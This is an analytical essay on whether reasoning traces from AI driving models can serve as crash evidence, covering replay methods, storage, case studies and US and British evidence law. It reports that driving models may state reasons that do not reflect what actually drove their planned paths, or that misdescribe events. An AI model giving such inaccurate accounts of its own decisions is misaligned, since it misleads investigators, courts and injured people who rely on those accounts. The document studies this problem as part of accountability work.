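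Holding back the trace risks losing evidence, since it might mention an object that investigators should look for before the scene changes or someone overwrites the data. One person could read it early to check for this and stay out of the analysis. The NTSB writes up the facts before analyzing them, which would make such a split easier. The carmaker is a harder problem. If only the carmaker can decode the log, as with the Ford modules, its engineers will have read the stated reason first, and they take part in the fact-finding alongside investigators who aren't supposed to know it yet.

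## Replaying a crash and checking the stated reason

To check a stated reason, an investigator can replay the crash by running the same software version on the recorded inputs. The investigator can then change one thing, such as the text or an object in the images, and see whether the planned path changes.

An unedited replay can show what the software did, including steps missing from the log. To learn whether a cyclist named in the reasoning trace affected the vehicle's path, the investigator has to erase the cyclist from the images and run the software again. Judging whether another driver would have avoided the crash requires a model of that driver, and the reliability of the answer depends on how accurate the model is.

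### The steps of a replay

A replay that tests a stated reason has four steps:

1. Recover everything the model received: the camera frames, the car's recent motion and the route instruction, all with their original timestamps.
2. Load the exact software version, including its settings and its weights (the numbers the network learned in training).
3. Run it without edits and compare the result with the text and path in the log.
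4. Change one thing, run it again, and compare the new path with the unedited one.

Without the unedited run, nobody could tell whether a new path came from the edit or from a fault in the replay. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar check in their experiments on driving models. Before editing a model's text, they fed it back in unchanged and regenerated the path with the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. When they edited images, they also kept the camera order, timestamps, image processing and driving instructions the same in both runs.

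### What can break a replay

Missing frames are the most obvious problem. AutoVLA plans each path from four frames per camera, taken half a second apart. If some of those frames are missing, the investigator has to guess what they contained, and a wrong guess would matter most in a crash where the object was visible only briefly.

A replay can also mislead if it uses the right weights with the wrong settings. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of whether driving models react to objects inserted into their path, gives an example. The AutoVLA paper describes the model's side cameras as front-left and front-right, which in the test's dataset point about 56 degrees from straight ahead. The released code uses cameras that point about 112 degrees from straight ahead, slightly backward. AutoVLA reacted a little more strongly with the cameras in the code, so a replay based on the paper's description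 would have shown slightly weaker reactions.

If the model samples randomly and the car did not save the seeds, a replay may not reproduce the failure. Suppose a model fails to slow for a cyclist in 2 percent of its draws. An investigator who ran it 100 times with new seeds would have a 13 percent chance of never seeing the failure, and might wrongly clear the software. If the car saved the reasoning text but not the seed, the investigator can at least make the model use that text in every run, so that only the path varies.

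Replaying a crash with updated weights is useful for judging a repair, but it does not reproduce the crash. After the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's simulation showed that a newer version of its software would have braked for the woman.

Timing is harder to restore. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests new software in simulation, often on recorded sensor data. In the car, the parts of the software run independently, each at its own pace. In simulation they would finish too early, so Waymo delays each part to match the 95th percentile of its running times on the road. This is a cautious choice for a safety test, but an investigator needs the delays that occurred in the crash, because a car at 35 mph travels about 5 feet in a tenth of a second.

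The order in which the parts receive each other's messages can also vary. Waymo ran its whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and the collision score for a group of scenarios usually changed by no more than 1.5 percent of the number of scenarios in the group. That is reassuring for a group, but an investigator has only one crash, and it could be one of the few scenarios that end in a collision on some runs and a near miss on others.

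Even a perfect replay can't show what would have happened after a different action. If the edited run brakes where the car did not, the later recordings no longer match what the car would have recorded. After one second of braking at 7 meters per second squared, the car would be about 11 feet behind the place where its camera took the next frame. The cyclist might also have noticed the car slowing and sped up or stopped. Kusano and colleagues exclude later collisions with other road users from their tests because they would have to estimate how those people behave.

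An edited replay is most reliable for the first path the model plans after the change. To test later paths, the investigator needs a simulator that generates new images, and driving models may rely more on their text when the images look artificial.

### Removing the object that the trace names

Erasing an object takes a lot of manual work. Manalu and colleagues took the object's name from the model's text and had other AI models find the object and outline it in every frame and camera view. People then corrected the outlines. Alpamayo 1.5 alone required 1,332 outlines, or between eight and nine per object.

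The researchers discarded cases in which traces of the erased object remained, such as the red glow of a car's taillights. An investigator who erased a bicycle from the replay of a crash at dusk would have to check for light from its lamp on the side of a van.

Five people gave the chosen editing method an average of 4.61 out of 5 for realism and clean removal, but a driving model might respond to flaws that people don't notice. A sensible control is to erase something of similar size that the text does not mention, such as a mailbox. If erasing the mailbox changes the path as much as erasing the cyclist does, the test provides little evidence that the cyclist itself affected the path.

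An unchanged path can be misleading too. Suppose a car stopped for both a red light and a cyclist. If the investigator erases only the cyclist or changes only the light to green, the car still stops for the other, so each test alone suggests that the object it changed did not matter. Only a run that changes both would show that the car was responding to them.

### A crash in which the car does not slow

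Suppose the imagined car logged "slow for the cyclist" two seconds before impact, but its event data recorder shows that the car stayed at 35 mph until it hit the bicycle.

The investigator can first work out whether braking would have helped. *ReactBench-AD* treats a collision as unavoidable if the car could not have prevented it with constant braking of up to 8 meters per second squared along its path. This test does not depend on the driving model. At 35 mph, a car braking at that maximum needs about 50 feet to stop. Two seconds before impact it was about 103 feet away, so it had room to stop.

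There are three main explanations. The software may have made a perception error, such as placing a cyclist who was already in the lane on the sidewalk. The path may not have depended on the trace. Or the software may have planned to slow, but the car did not carry out the command. The following runs help distinguish these explanations.

| Run | If the planned path slows | If the planned path holds 35 mph |
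| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded inputs, no edits | The car did not carry out the plan | The fault lies in the software, so the other runs are worth doing |
| Same images, text changed to "stop, cyclist in our lane" | The path can respond to text in this scene | The path ignored the trace |
| Same text, cyclist redrawn in the same place but easy to see | A perception error is likely | The software might not have slowed for any cyclist there |

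If the car saved its planned path, the investigator can answer the first question from the log and use the replay as a check. If the planned path slows but the car's speed stays constant, that suggests the failure came after planning. The investigator should then check the braking command, the brake pressure, and any other system that could have overridden the command. A replay cannot show whether a command reached the brakes that night.

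If the path holds 35 mph, more than one explanation may be true at once. The part of the model that wrote the text may have recognized the cyclist while the path generator, working from the same images, did not respond. In that case, changing the text would have no effect, but making the cyclist clearer in the images would slow the car. Better text would not fix the path generator's failure to use the trace or its poor handling of an unclear view.

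Erasing the cyclist from the images and rerunning the model is the natural test when a car has slowed, but it is of little use here because the car did not respond to the cyclist. The rerun could still help check the model's stated reason. If the model writes "slow for the cyclist" when the images contain no cyclist, it may have invented one or mistaken something else for the bicycle.

The investigator would also need a paraphrase of the original text as a control, and several seeds for each version. Five versions with 20 seeds each make 100 runs. Even if each run took 10.5 seconds, as AutoVLA did to produce a path with full reasoning, all 100 would take under 20 minutes, much less time than preparing the images.

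### Santa Monica: estimating what a human would have done

On the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary facts, drawn partly from a school surveillance camera and the car's cameras.

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned onto 24th Street. Five vehicles were waiting in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead of it. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the curb, and reported minor injuries. A remote assistance agent in Michigan called 911.

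The speed limit at the scene was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier, only about two seconds before impact. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account on March 3, 2026.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

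Waymo did not name the model in that statement. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks it was similar to NIEON, Waymo's model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, explains how NIEON works. People follow written guidelines to mark by hand when a surprising event begins and when it has become clear. The model calculates a response time from those two points. The modeled driver then swerves or brakes, with deceleration rising quickly to 8.3 meters per second squared.

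In some ways this is a demanding standard. Scanlon and colleagues point out that no real driver is always attentive. According to Kusano and colleagues, the model is given the best outcome from braking, swerving left and swerving right, while a person would have to choose one. Waymo also uses a faster response for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

But the result is very sensitive to the response time. If the Waymo braked the same way as the model human, the entire difference between hitting at 6 mph and at 14 mph comes from braking about a quarter of a second earlier. If the model human had started braking a tenth of a second sooner than Waymo's estimate implies, the impact speed would have been between 11 and 12 mph. Someone outside the company would need the two marked points and the response-time settings to check the 14 mph figure.

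### The speed before the girl appeared

A more basic objection is that NIEON's model human inherits the Waymo car's movements before the emergency, including its speed. Scanlon and colleagues say they designed it this way to compare only the emergency response. They list "managing occlusions", meaning driving with care around things that block the view, among the behaviors it does not test. If Waymo used NIEON, the model human also approached the line of cars at 17 mph.

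A slightly lower speed could have mattered a lot. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car traveling at about 16 mph in the same distance, since √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9. If the car had kept to the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left, and she had appeared at the same distance and it had braked equally hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. A slower car would also have been somewhere else when she ran out, so this calculation doesn't show what would have happened. But a comparison that starts at 17 mph leaves out one of the most important choices, how fast to drive.

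In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a robotaxi should be compared with a careful driver who adjusts to visible risks, and that it is normal for children to appear between cars during a school drop-off. He told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes but older drivers have much better safety records.

NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), and is asking whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo could reply that many drivers are not careful, and that someone who was speeding or looking at a phone might have hit the girl much harder. That would be a fair point about the average driver, but it would not answer NHTSA's question.

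The models of human drivers that regulators use have similar weaknesses. UN Regulation 157 includes models of a competent and careful driver as a benchmark for automated systems. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) tested these models in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* and found that they did not perform like competent and careful drivers in near-crashes where another vehicle cut in.

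In June 2026, Waymo introduced ReD, a newer model that it says can also represent how a driver anticipates risks before a conflict begins (Waymo, 2026). That would address Koopman's objection if it works for cases like this one. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) tested the underlying model on three situations: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to yield at an intersection. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two, then used the same settings on the third, where it also reproduced human behavior closely. None of the tests involved a pedestrian, and the model assumes that the other vehicle does not react.

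Waymo has released ReD's research code for noncommercial use, so outsiders can examine the model. They would also need data from the Santa Monica crash to check an estimate for it. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

### What it would cost to store

At 100 bytes per sentence and ten sentences a second, 30 seconds of reasoning text come to only 30 kilobytes.

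The images needed to check it are far larger. One uncompressed color image of 1280 by 963 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colors, takes about 3.7 megabytes, as much as 123 of those 30-second text logs.

| 30 seconds of data | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| Random seeds, 8 bytes for each of 300 paths | 2.4 kB |
| Reasoning text | 30 kB |
| Images from three cameras, two per second each | 670 MB |
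| Images from four cameras, ten per second each | 4.4 GB |

The third row uses AutoVLA's number of cameras and frame rate, so the storage needed depends heavily on the model. Compression would make the images much smaller but would also alter them slightly, so either the car would have to save the images as the model received them, or the investigator would have to show that compression does not change the path.

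Four cameras at ten images a second produce about 150 megabytes every second, or more than 500 gigabytes an hour. A car could keep the last 30 seconds in temporary memory and save them only after a crash, but it would then need enough reserve power to write several gigabytes.

The software is also large. A model with 10 billion weights takes up 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. But every car with that version has the same weights, so the maker can keep one copy. The car needs to store only a version number and a hash, which is a short code calculated from the software file. If anyone altered the weights, the hash would change.

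The seeds and the hash are the most useful data to save for their size, since a few kilobytes could make a replay exact rather than approximate. The text takes less storage than the images, but a carmaker that saved the text without the images would be unable to test it.

### Proposals for recorders

Engineers have proposed recorders that go beyond what the law requires. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states so investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

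Standards bodies have addressed parts of this idea. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering association IEEE on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes accident investigators among the groups that need explanations. IEEE 1616.1 covers data storage systems for automated driving. SAE International's J3197 defines a minimum set of data and a common format for automated driving systems, to supplement the event data recorder when there may be no human driver to describe the crash.

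These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. A common format would help investigators read a record without the maker's tools. Doing so was a serious problem with the Fords. A replay would also require the maker's software.

### Who would run the replay

The maker is the obvious candidate to replay a crash because it has the software, the right computers and the people who understand them. Uber filled this role after the Tempe crash. But a maker has an interest in the result, and it could run many versions of the replay and present the most favorable one.

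An independent laboratory would avoid that conflict. Manalu and colleagues ran the four models they tested themselves, without retraining them, because the developers had released them publicly. For a commercial car, the maker would have to deposit a copy of each software version with a laboratory or agency that could protect its trade secrets. The laboratory would also need the surrounding software and suitable hardware, or the timing could differ from the car's.

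It may be more practical for the maker to run the replay under the investigators' direction. The investigators would check the hash, watch the unedited run, and receive every output, including those from failed attempts.

The NTSB's rules let a company's technical staff help establish facts but keep them out of the analysis. A replay makes fact-finding and analysis harder to separate, because choosing which object to erase or which sentence to change is part of the analysis. The investigators should therefore choose the edits themselves and write down, before the first run, which result would support each explanation.

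## What reasoning traces would have added to past investigations

No public record of the cases described so far seems to contain a reasoning trace, so the table is a thought experiment. It assumes that each car wrote and saved a sentence of reasoning before planning each path, and shows what investigators might have learned from those sentences and how they might have been misled. The quoted sentences are invented.

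| Case | Question left open | Record that settled it or was missing | What a trace could have added | How it could have misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williston, 2016 | Did the software detect the truck? | Missing: a perception record | A mention of the truck | "Slowing for the truck" would have matched a fall in motor torque that came from a downhill grade |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Did the driver or the software start the turn? | Missing: separate readings of the driver's and the motor's force on the wheel | A sign that the software took the gore for a lane | A model can write a reason for a turn that the driver started |
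| Tempe, 2018 | Why did the software never class the woman as a pedestrian? | The log settled most other questions | Possibly the feature that suggested a vehicle or a bicycle | One smooth sentence could hide the repeated changes of class |
| Key Largo, 2019 | Why did the software plan a path through a parked car? | The recovered snapshot shows the path | Whether the model treated the parked car as an obstacle | "Road clear, holding speed" would leave out the driver's foot on the accelerator |
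| San Francisco (Cruise), 2023 | Why did the car move again after it stopped? | Cruise's data showed that the software had registered a side impact | The same false classification, in words | A reader could take the side impact for a fact |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Did the sensors detect the Honda? | Missing: the BlueCruise module held nothing on the crash | A mention of the Honda, if the text survived | "Road clear" would hide the rule against responding to stationary vehicles above 65 mph |
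| Philadelphia, 2024 | Did the software track the Elantra before it logged it? | Missing: data on anything but the lead vehicle | An earlier mention of a stopped car | A stock phrase could look like an observation, as the default entry "Moving" did |
| Anhui, 2025 | How much of the braking was the driver's? | Missing from the published timeline: separate entries for the car and the driver | The moment when the model first named the barrier | "Braking for the barrier" would credit the car with the driver's braking |
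| Austin, 2026 | Why did the car pass the school bus? | The exchange with remote assistance, without the images the agent saw | Whether the model still registered the stop arms after the reply | Text that cited only the reply could hide a fault in the software |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Was 17 mph too fast beside a line of waiting cars? | The speed is on record, but the question is one of judgment | Whether the school or the waiting cars affected the planned speed | "Proceeding with caution" would sound careful at any speed |

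In five of the ten cases (Williston, Mountain View, San Antonio, Philadelphia and Anhui), investigators lacked a measurement or a list of objects, and a sentence from a reasoning trace would have been a weak substitute for either.

### San Antonio: the text would have gone with the module

The natural place to store a reasoning trace in the San Antonio car was the BlueCruise module, with the camera images and detections. That module saved no data from the crash, so a trace stored there would have been lost too.

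Text is small enough to keep in two places. Fifty sentences from the last five seconds would take about 5 kilobytes, and the driver-monitoring module did save its last five seconds. A copy sent to Ford would have been less useful, because the last data Ford received before the crash ended 6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 660 feet from the Honda. The sentences that mattered most would probably have come later.

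If the text had survived and read "lane clear, holding speed", investigators would have learned that the model had not written about the Honda, but not whether the sensors had detected it. The text might also have left out the 65 mph rule, because a model need not mention a restriction that engineers programmed separately. Investigators would still have needed Ford's description of its design.

The car did record one interpretation, the driver-monitoring system's rating of the driver as attentive. Investigators could reject it because the same module had also stored his gaze readings. If it had stored only the rating, his claim that he was paying attention would have seemed much stronger. Investigators would have the same difficulty checking a model's interpretation if its reasoning trace were saved without camera images.

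The rating was also easier to interpret than free text would be. Ford could explain the rule behind its distraction timer, but no comparable rule determines when a driving model writes "clear" or "cautious".

### Tempe: the log already contained more

At 1.5 seconds before impact, a model in the Uber car might have written "steer right around the stationary object". This would have accurately described the plan and the reason for it, but omitted the underlying cause. The log shows that the software had already reclassified the woman several times and discarded her earlier positions each time. Uber later fixed that fault, but someone who had only the sentence would have had no reason to look for it.

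Logs compare less favorably with reasoning traces in newer cars. Uber's software had separate parts that passed object classes and predicted paths to one another, so each step produced data that could be logged. If a car runs most of these steps through one neural network, the reasoning text may be the only intermediate output between the images and the car's path that an investigator can read.

Developers could make the sentence easier to check by saving a link between it and the part of the image it describes. Nvidia says in its announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super that the model can answer questions about a scene and link its answers to regions of the camera image. A saved link would show which vehicle "the stopped truck" was. The link would have to be recorded during the drive, because a model that answers an investigator's question after the crash is only describing the images again.

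### San Francisco: a real reason that misdescribes the event

After the Cruise car hit the pedestrian, its trace might have read "side impact, pulling over to the outer lane". This would have shown investigators at once why the car moved again. But it would have misdescribed the collision and wrongly implied that the car was not already in the outermost lane. Investigators would have to treat the trace as evidence of how the software classified the situation, not of what happened on the street.

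*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of responsibility for AI systems, treats software as a means of carrying out its developer's design choices, not as something that can be liable. On that view, the sentence would be evidence about Cruise. Its engineers had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact, and that rule could operate even when the software had no location for the pedestrian.

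The sentence might have helped in the meetings where internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the whole video. An official who read that the car was "pulling over" after the impact would have had a reason to ask about the second movement. But Cruise would have held the text, as it held the video, and its staff did not bring up the dragging. A company can also keep written reasons from the public. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla redacted the reasons for crashes in which its cars had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged.

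### Austin: words that the car and the agent used

The Austin incident is the best case for keeping a record in words. The NTSB's preliminary account, published 50 days after the incident, already pointed to a human error. A remote agent had answered "No" to a question about a school bus with active signals. Video alone would have shown the car stopping correctly and then driving past the bus for no visible reason.

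Investigators could also check the answer against footage from the bus's stop-arm cameras, which record vehicles that pass while the arms are out. The weather was clear and the light was good. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and the account includes no reason for any of them.

The exchange is stronger evidence than a reasoning trace because the car and the agent communicated through it. The agent had to answer the car's question, and the car received that answer before it moved. Many driving models, by contrast, can plan a path without using their reasoning text.

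Even so, the exchange does not prove that the reply made the car leave. Waymo had recently recalled its software over cars that passed stopped school buses, so this car might have left anyway. If a trace had read "agent reports no active signals, proceeding", investigators could have tested that explanation by replaying the scene with the reply changed to "Yes". Without that test, taking the trace at face value would put all the blame on the agent.

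### What developers, regulators and lawyers have said

Developers mostly promote traces as a tool for their own work. Nvidia says that Alpamayo 2 Super's outputs make decisions "easier to understand, critique and validate", and that the model's traces fit into the company's safety-validation process. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), written by an engineer at the self-driving company Motional, describes a car that brakes suddenly on a clear road and leaves its driver, passenger or test engineer wondering why. Investigating a death requires a higher standard of proof than either of these uses.

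Journalists have linked displayed reasoning to crashes more directly. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* says such reasoning matters enormously because regulators and courts will want to know why a car acted as it did. They will want to know that, but the displayed reasoning may not explain the car's action.

In a policy paper, the British government accepted that AI systems may be somewhat opaque, provided that they are explainable enough to hold someone accountable, roughly as human drivers are now. Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* that the rules of evidence make this impossible, because courts need reliable evidence and an explanation generated after the event only estimates what the software did.

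A reasoning trace avoids part of this criticism because the model generates it before the path. But if the model can generate the path without relying on the trace, the trace may still not describe how the software chose that path.

According to Pattinson and colleagues, the IEEE 7001 transparency standard recommends that systems store the logic behind each high-level decision for investigators and courts, but states that this is not possible for complex neural networks. For those, it recommends periodically saving all the network's weights (its connection strengths) so that investigators can try to reproduce its outputs. This recommendation supports replaying the network more than recording its reasons, though a hash would identify the network version in far less space than the saved weights.

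### Leads for investigators and proof for courts

An investigator can treat a trace as a lead and test it, but a court has to decide whether a jury should hear it. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records of autonomous systems, with the same record used both for learning without blame and for deciding who caused how much harm.

Lawyers can obtain the NTSB's factual material but cannot use its reports in a civil suit for damages. A jury might therefore see the reason recorded in a car's reasoning trace without the NTSB's analysis of why that reason was unreliable.

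The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule is unlikely to apply to AI output. That rule generally excludes statements made outside court if someone offers them to prove that their content is true. It relies on cross-examination to deal with unreliable statements, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

The committee compares AI output to expert opinion instead. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, including when the expert relies on AI. It does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without an expert, so the committee drafted a new Rule 707. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

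The draft defines AI broadly enough to include a driving model, but it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Whether it covered a trace might therefore depend on what the lawyer wanted to prove. The Cruise software's "side impact" label looks like an ordinary machine record if a lawyer offers it only to show how the software classified the collision. But if a lawyer wants to prove why a car braked, a trace that says "because of the bicycle" looks much more like an expert's opinion.

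The committee's note to the draft says that judges would usually consider several things, including:

- whether tests validated the process in conditions similar to the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output
- whether independent groups have evaluated the system
- whether the other side has access to the system and enough information about how it works

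If nobody can explain how the output was produced, the court should usually find that the party offering it has not shown it to be reliable. Validation studies showing a low error rate could overcome that objection. For a reasoning trace, the relevant error rate would be how often the stated cause is wrong, which a good driving score does not measure. Experiments such as those by Manalu and colleagues, who found that the text and the driving were only weakly connected, would help the party opposing the trace more than the party offering it.

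The note also suggests attacking AI output by showing that it was inconsistent on other occasions. Replaying the same images through the same software could show this if the second run gave a different reason. The opponent would then have a rough equivalent of cross-examination.

### Disputes over access and authenticity

The draft rule may never become law. The committee decided in May 2026 not to publish it for further comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward dropping the project.

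Lawyers had already raised practical problems with Rule 707 in testimony for the committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments* (2026). Robert Friedman, a partner at King & Spalding, warned that parties might improperly present AI opinions as routine business records, which require only reasonable notice and a chance to inspect them. A carmaker that saved traces from every trip could try this. Friedman also expected disputes over logs, trade secrets and whether anyone could reproduce an output. Mark Abramowitz of DiCello Levitt asked whether a party would have to hand over all of its source code.

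Courts would also need to know that a trace is genuine, since anyone with the crash images could generate a similar one later. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has a working draft of a rule on fabricated evidence that would cover text. Under it, a party challenging a trace would first have to present evidence that AI had fabricated it. The party offering the trace would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. A reliable timestamp and a matching replay would help with this. The committee does not think the rule is needed yet.

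British courts presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record, unless someone presents evidence to the contrary. This favors whoever holds the computer. Pattinson and colleagues recall the Post Office scandal, in which the faulty Horizon system produced false evidence of fraud or negligence against many people who ran local branches.

They also imagine a self-driving car that hits a bollard just before roadworks on a rainy day, while the person in the driver's seat is reading a book. The insurer calls that person 80 percent responsible. An explanation produced after the crash might indicate that rain made the car detect the roadworks too late. Few outside experts would know the system well enough to challenge that explanation, and a court is more likely to accept it if the injured person cannot afford an expert.

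A trace that mentioned rain could have the same effect. Strictly, the presumption concerns whether the computer was working properly. A driving model can work as designed and still write a false reason, so a court would have to consider separately whether the reason was true.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. Pattinson and colleagues note that this standard concerns how the car performs, so a court could arguably apply it without examining the software's decisions. They also discuss presuming the car responsible after any crash, so that the maker, who has the data, would have to prove otherwise.

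### The argument for recording traces

The argument for recording reasoning traces is that they show what the system treated as important, saving them takes few resources, and investigators can check them. Cars that generate traces should therefore save them.

A trace doesn't necessarily show what mattered to the model's choice of path, because the path may have depended on something the model didn't write down. But if a trace mentions an object, that is reasonable evidence that the model had registered it. When researchers erased an object from the images, the models they tested stopped describing it as present. In Williston, a sentence about the truck would have been a valuable clue that the software had detected it. The absence of such a sentence would have been much weaker evidence that the software had missed the truck, because a short text leaves out most of what is on the road.

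Reasoning text takes up little storage, but a car needs computing time to generate it. Nvidia presents Alpamayo 2 Super as a model for cloud-based development, from which companies can train smaller models to run in production cars. A commenter quoted in *Nvidia releases open reasoning model for autonomous vehicles* warns that compression "usually keeps the behavior and loses the account of why". The small storage requirement is therefore a good reason to save text that a car already generates, but not to require every car to generate it.

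Whether a trace can be checked depends on who wants to check it. The NTSB might get the images, the exact software and the maker's help, while an injured person may get none of these. The Australian research center ADM+S points out that courts already have procedures for balancing commercial secrets against disclosure. Those procedures could give the injured person access, but they would still need a way to pay for an expert.

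### The argument against relying on them

Opponents can reply that a reasoning trace may not show what caused the vehicle's behavior, that people find it convincing anyway, and that it could displace better data or help the manufacturer defend itself.

The first premise is well supported for several current models, but it is an objection to their design, not to recorded reasons in general. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net, a method that translates a driving system's processing into concepts people can understand. Those concepts are the only input to the part of the system that makes the final decision, so the decision has to depend on them. Researchers have tried CW-Net on a real car with a safety driver. However, its concepts are labels for types of driving situations, which give an investigator less detail than a sentence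 about a particular cyclist would.

Rimkus' *Why the future of trucking litigation is an expert arms race* illustrates the claim that traces persuade. It quotes an expert who predicts that juries will hear from the truck itself, and that "vehicles don't give conflicting testimony, don't forget, and don't get nervous". But a driving model can produce conflicting accounts of the same images on different runs, and a juror who saw only the saved account would not know that.

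But many kinds of vivid evidence persuade people, and courts still admit some of them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Investigators can also study the physical evidence before they read the reasoning trace. These precautions would probably help, though psychologists have found that a warning on its own does little to reduce confirmation bias.

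A trace would draw regulators' and engineers' attention away from better data, even though it would not compete with that data for storage. If a regulator asked for explainable cars, a maker could offer traces and keep its object lists and images to itself. Other ways of explaining a failure do not depend on what the car wrote. King's College London's *Driverless cars are on the rise* (2026) describes algorithms that review past events to explain why a specific failure happened. Demand for such methods could fall if everyone treated the trace as the answer. But a maker might withhold better data even if it had no trace to offer, so requiring the images as well would be a more direct remedy than discarding the trace.

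Some researchers present helping a maker defend itself as a benefit of logs. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for building traffic law into driving software, says that logs could show in court that a car broke a rule only slightly and for a legally justified reason. In its sample entry, the car crossed a lane boundary by 0.2 meters to avoid an obstacle, which is described as an acceptable deviation in an emergency. That entry combines a measurement of distance, a claim about why the car crossed the line, and a legal conclusion that doing so was acceptable, and all three could look equally factual in one line of a log.

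A maker's defense can still be correct. According to Tesla, the driver's foot was on the accelerator in the Key Largo crash, and a court should know that. Traces can also hurt the company that stores them. A trace reading "side impact, pulling over" might have hurt Cruise. Access is unfair because a maker can search every trace its cars have recorded and choose the helpful ones, while the injured person sees only what the maker hands over.
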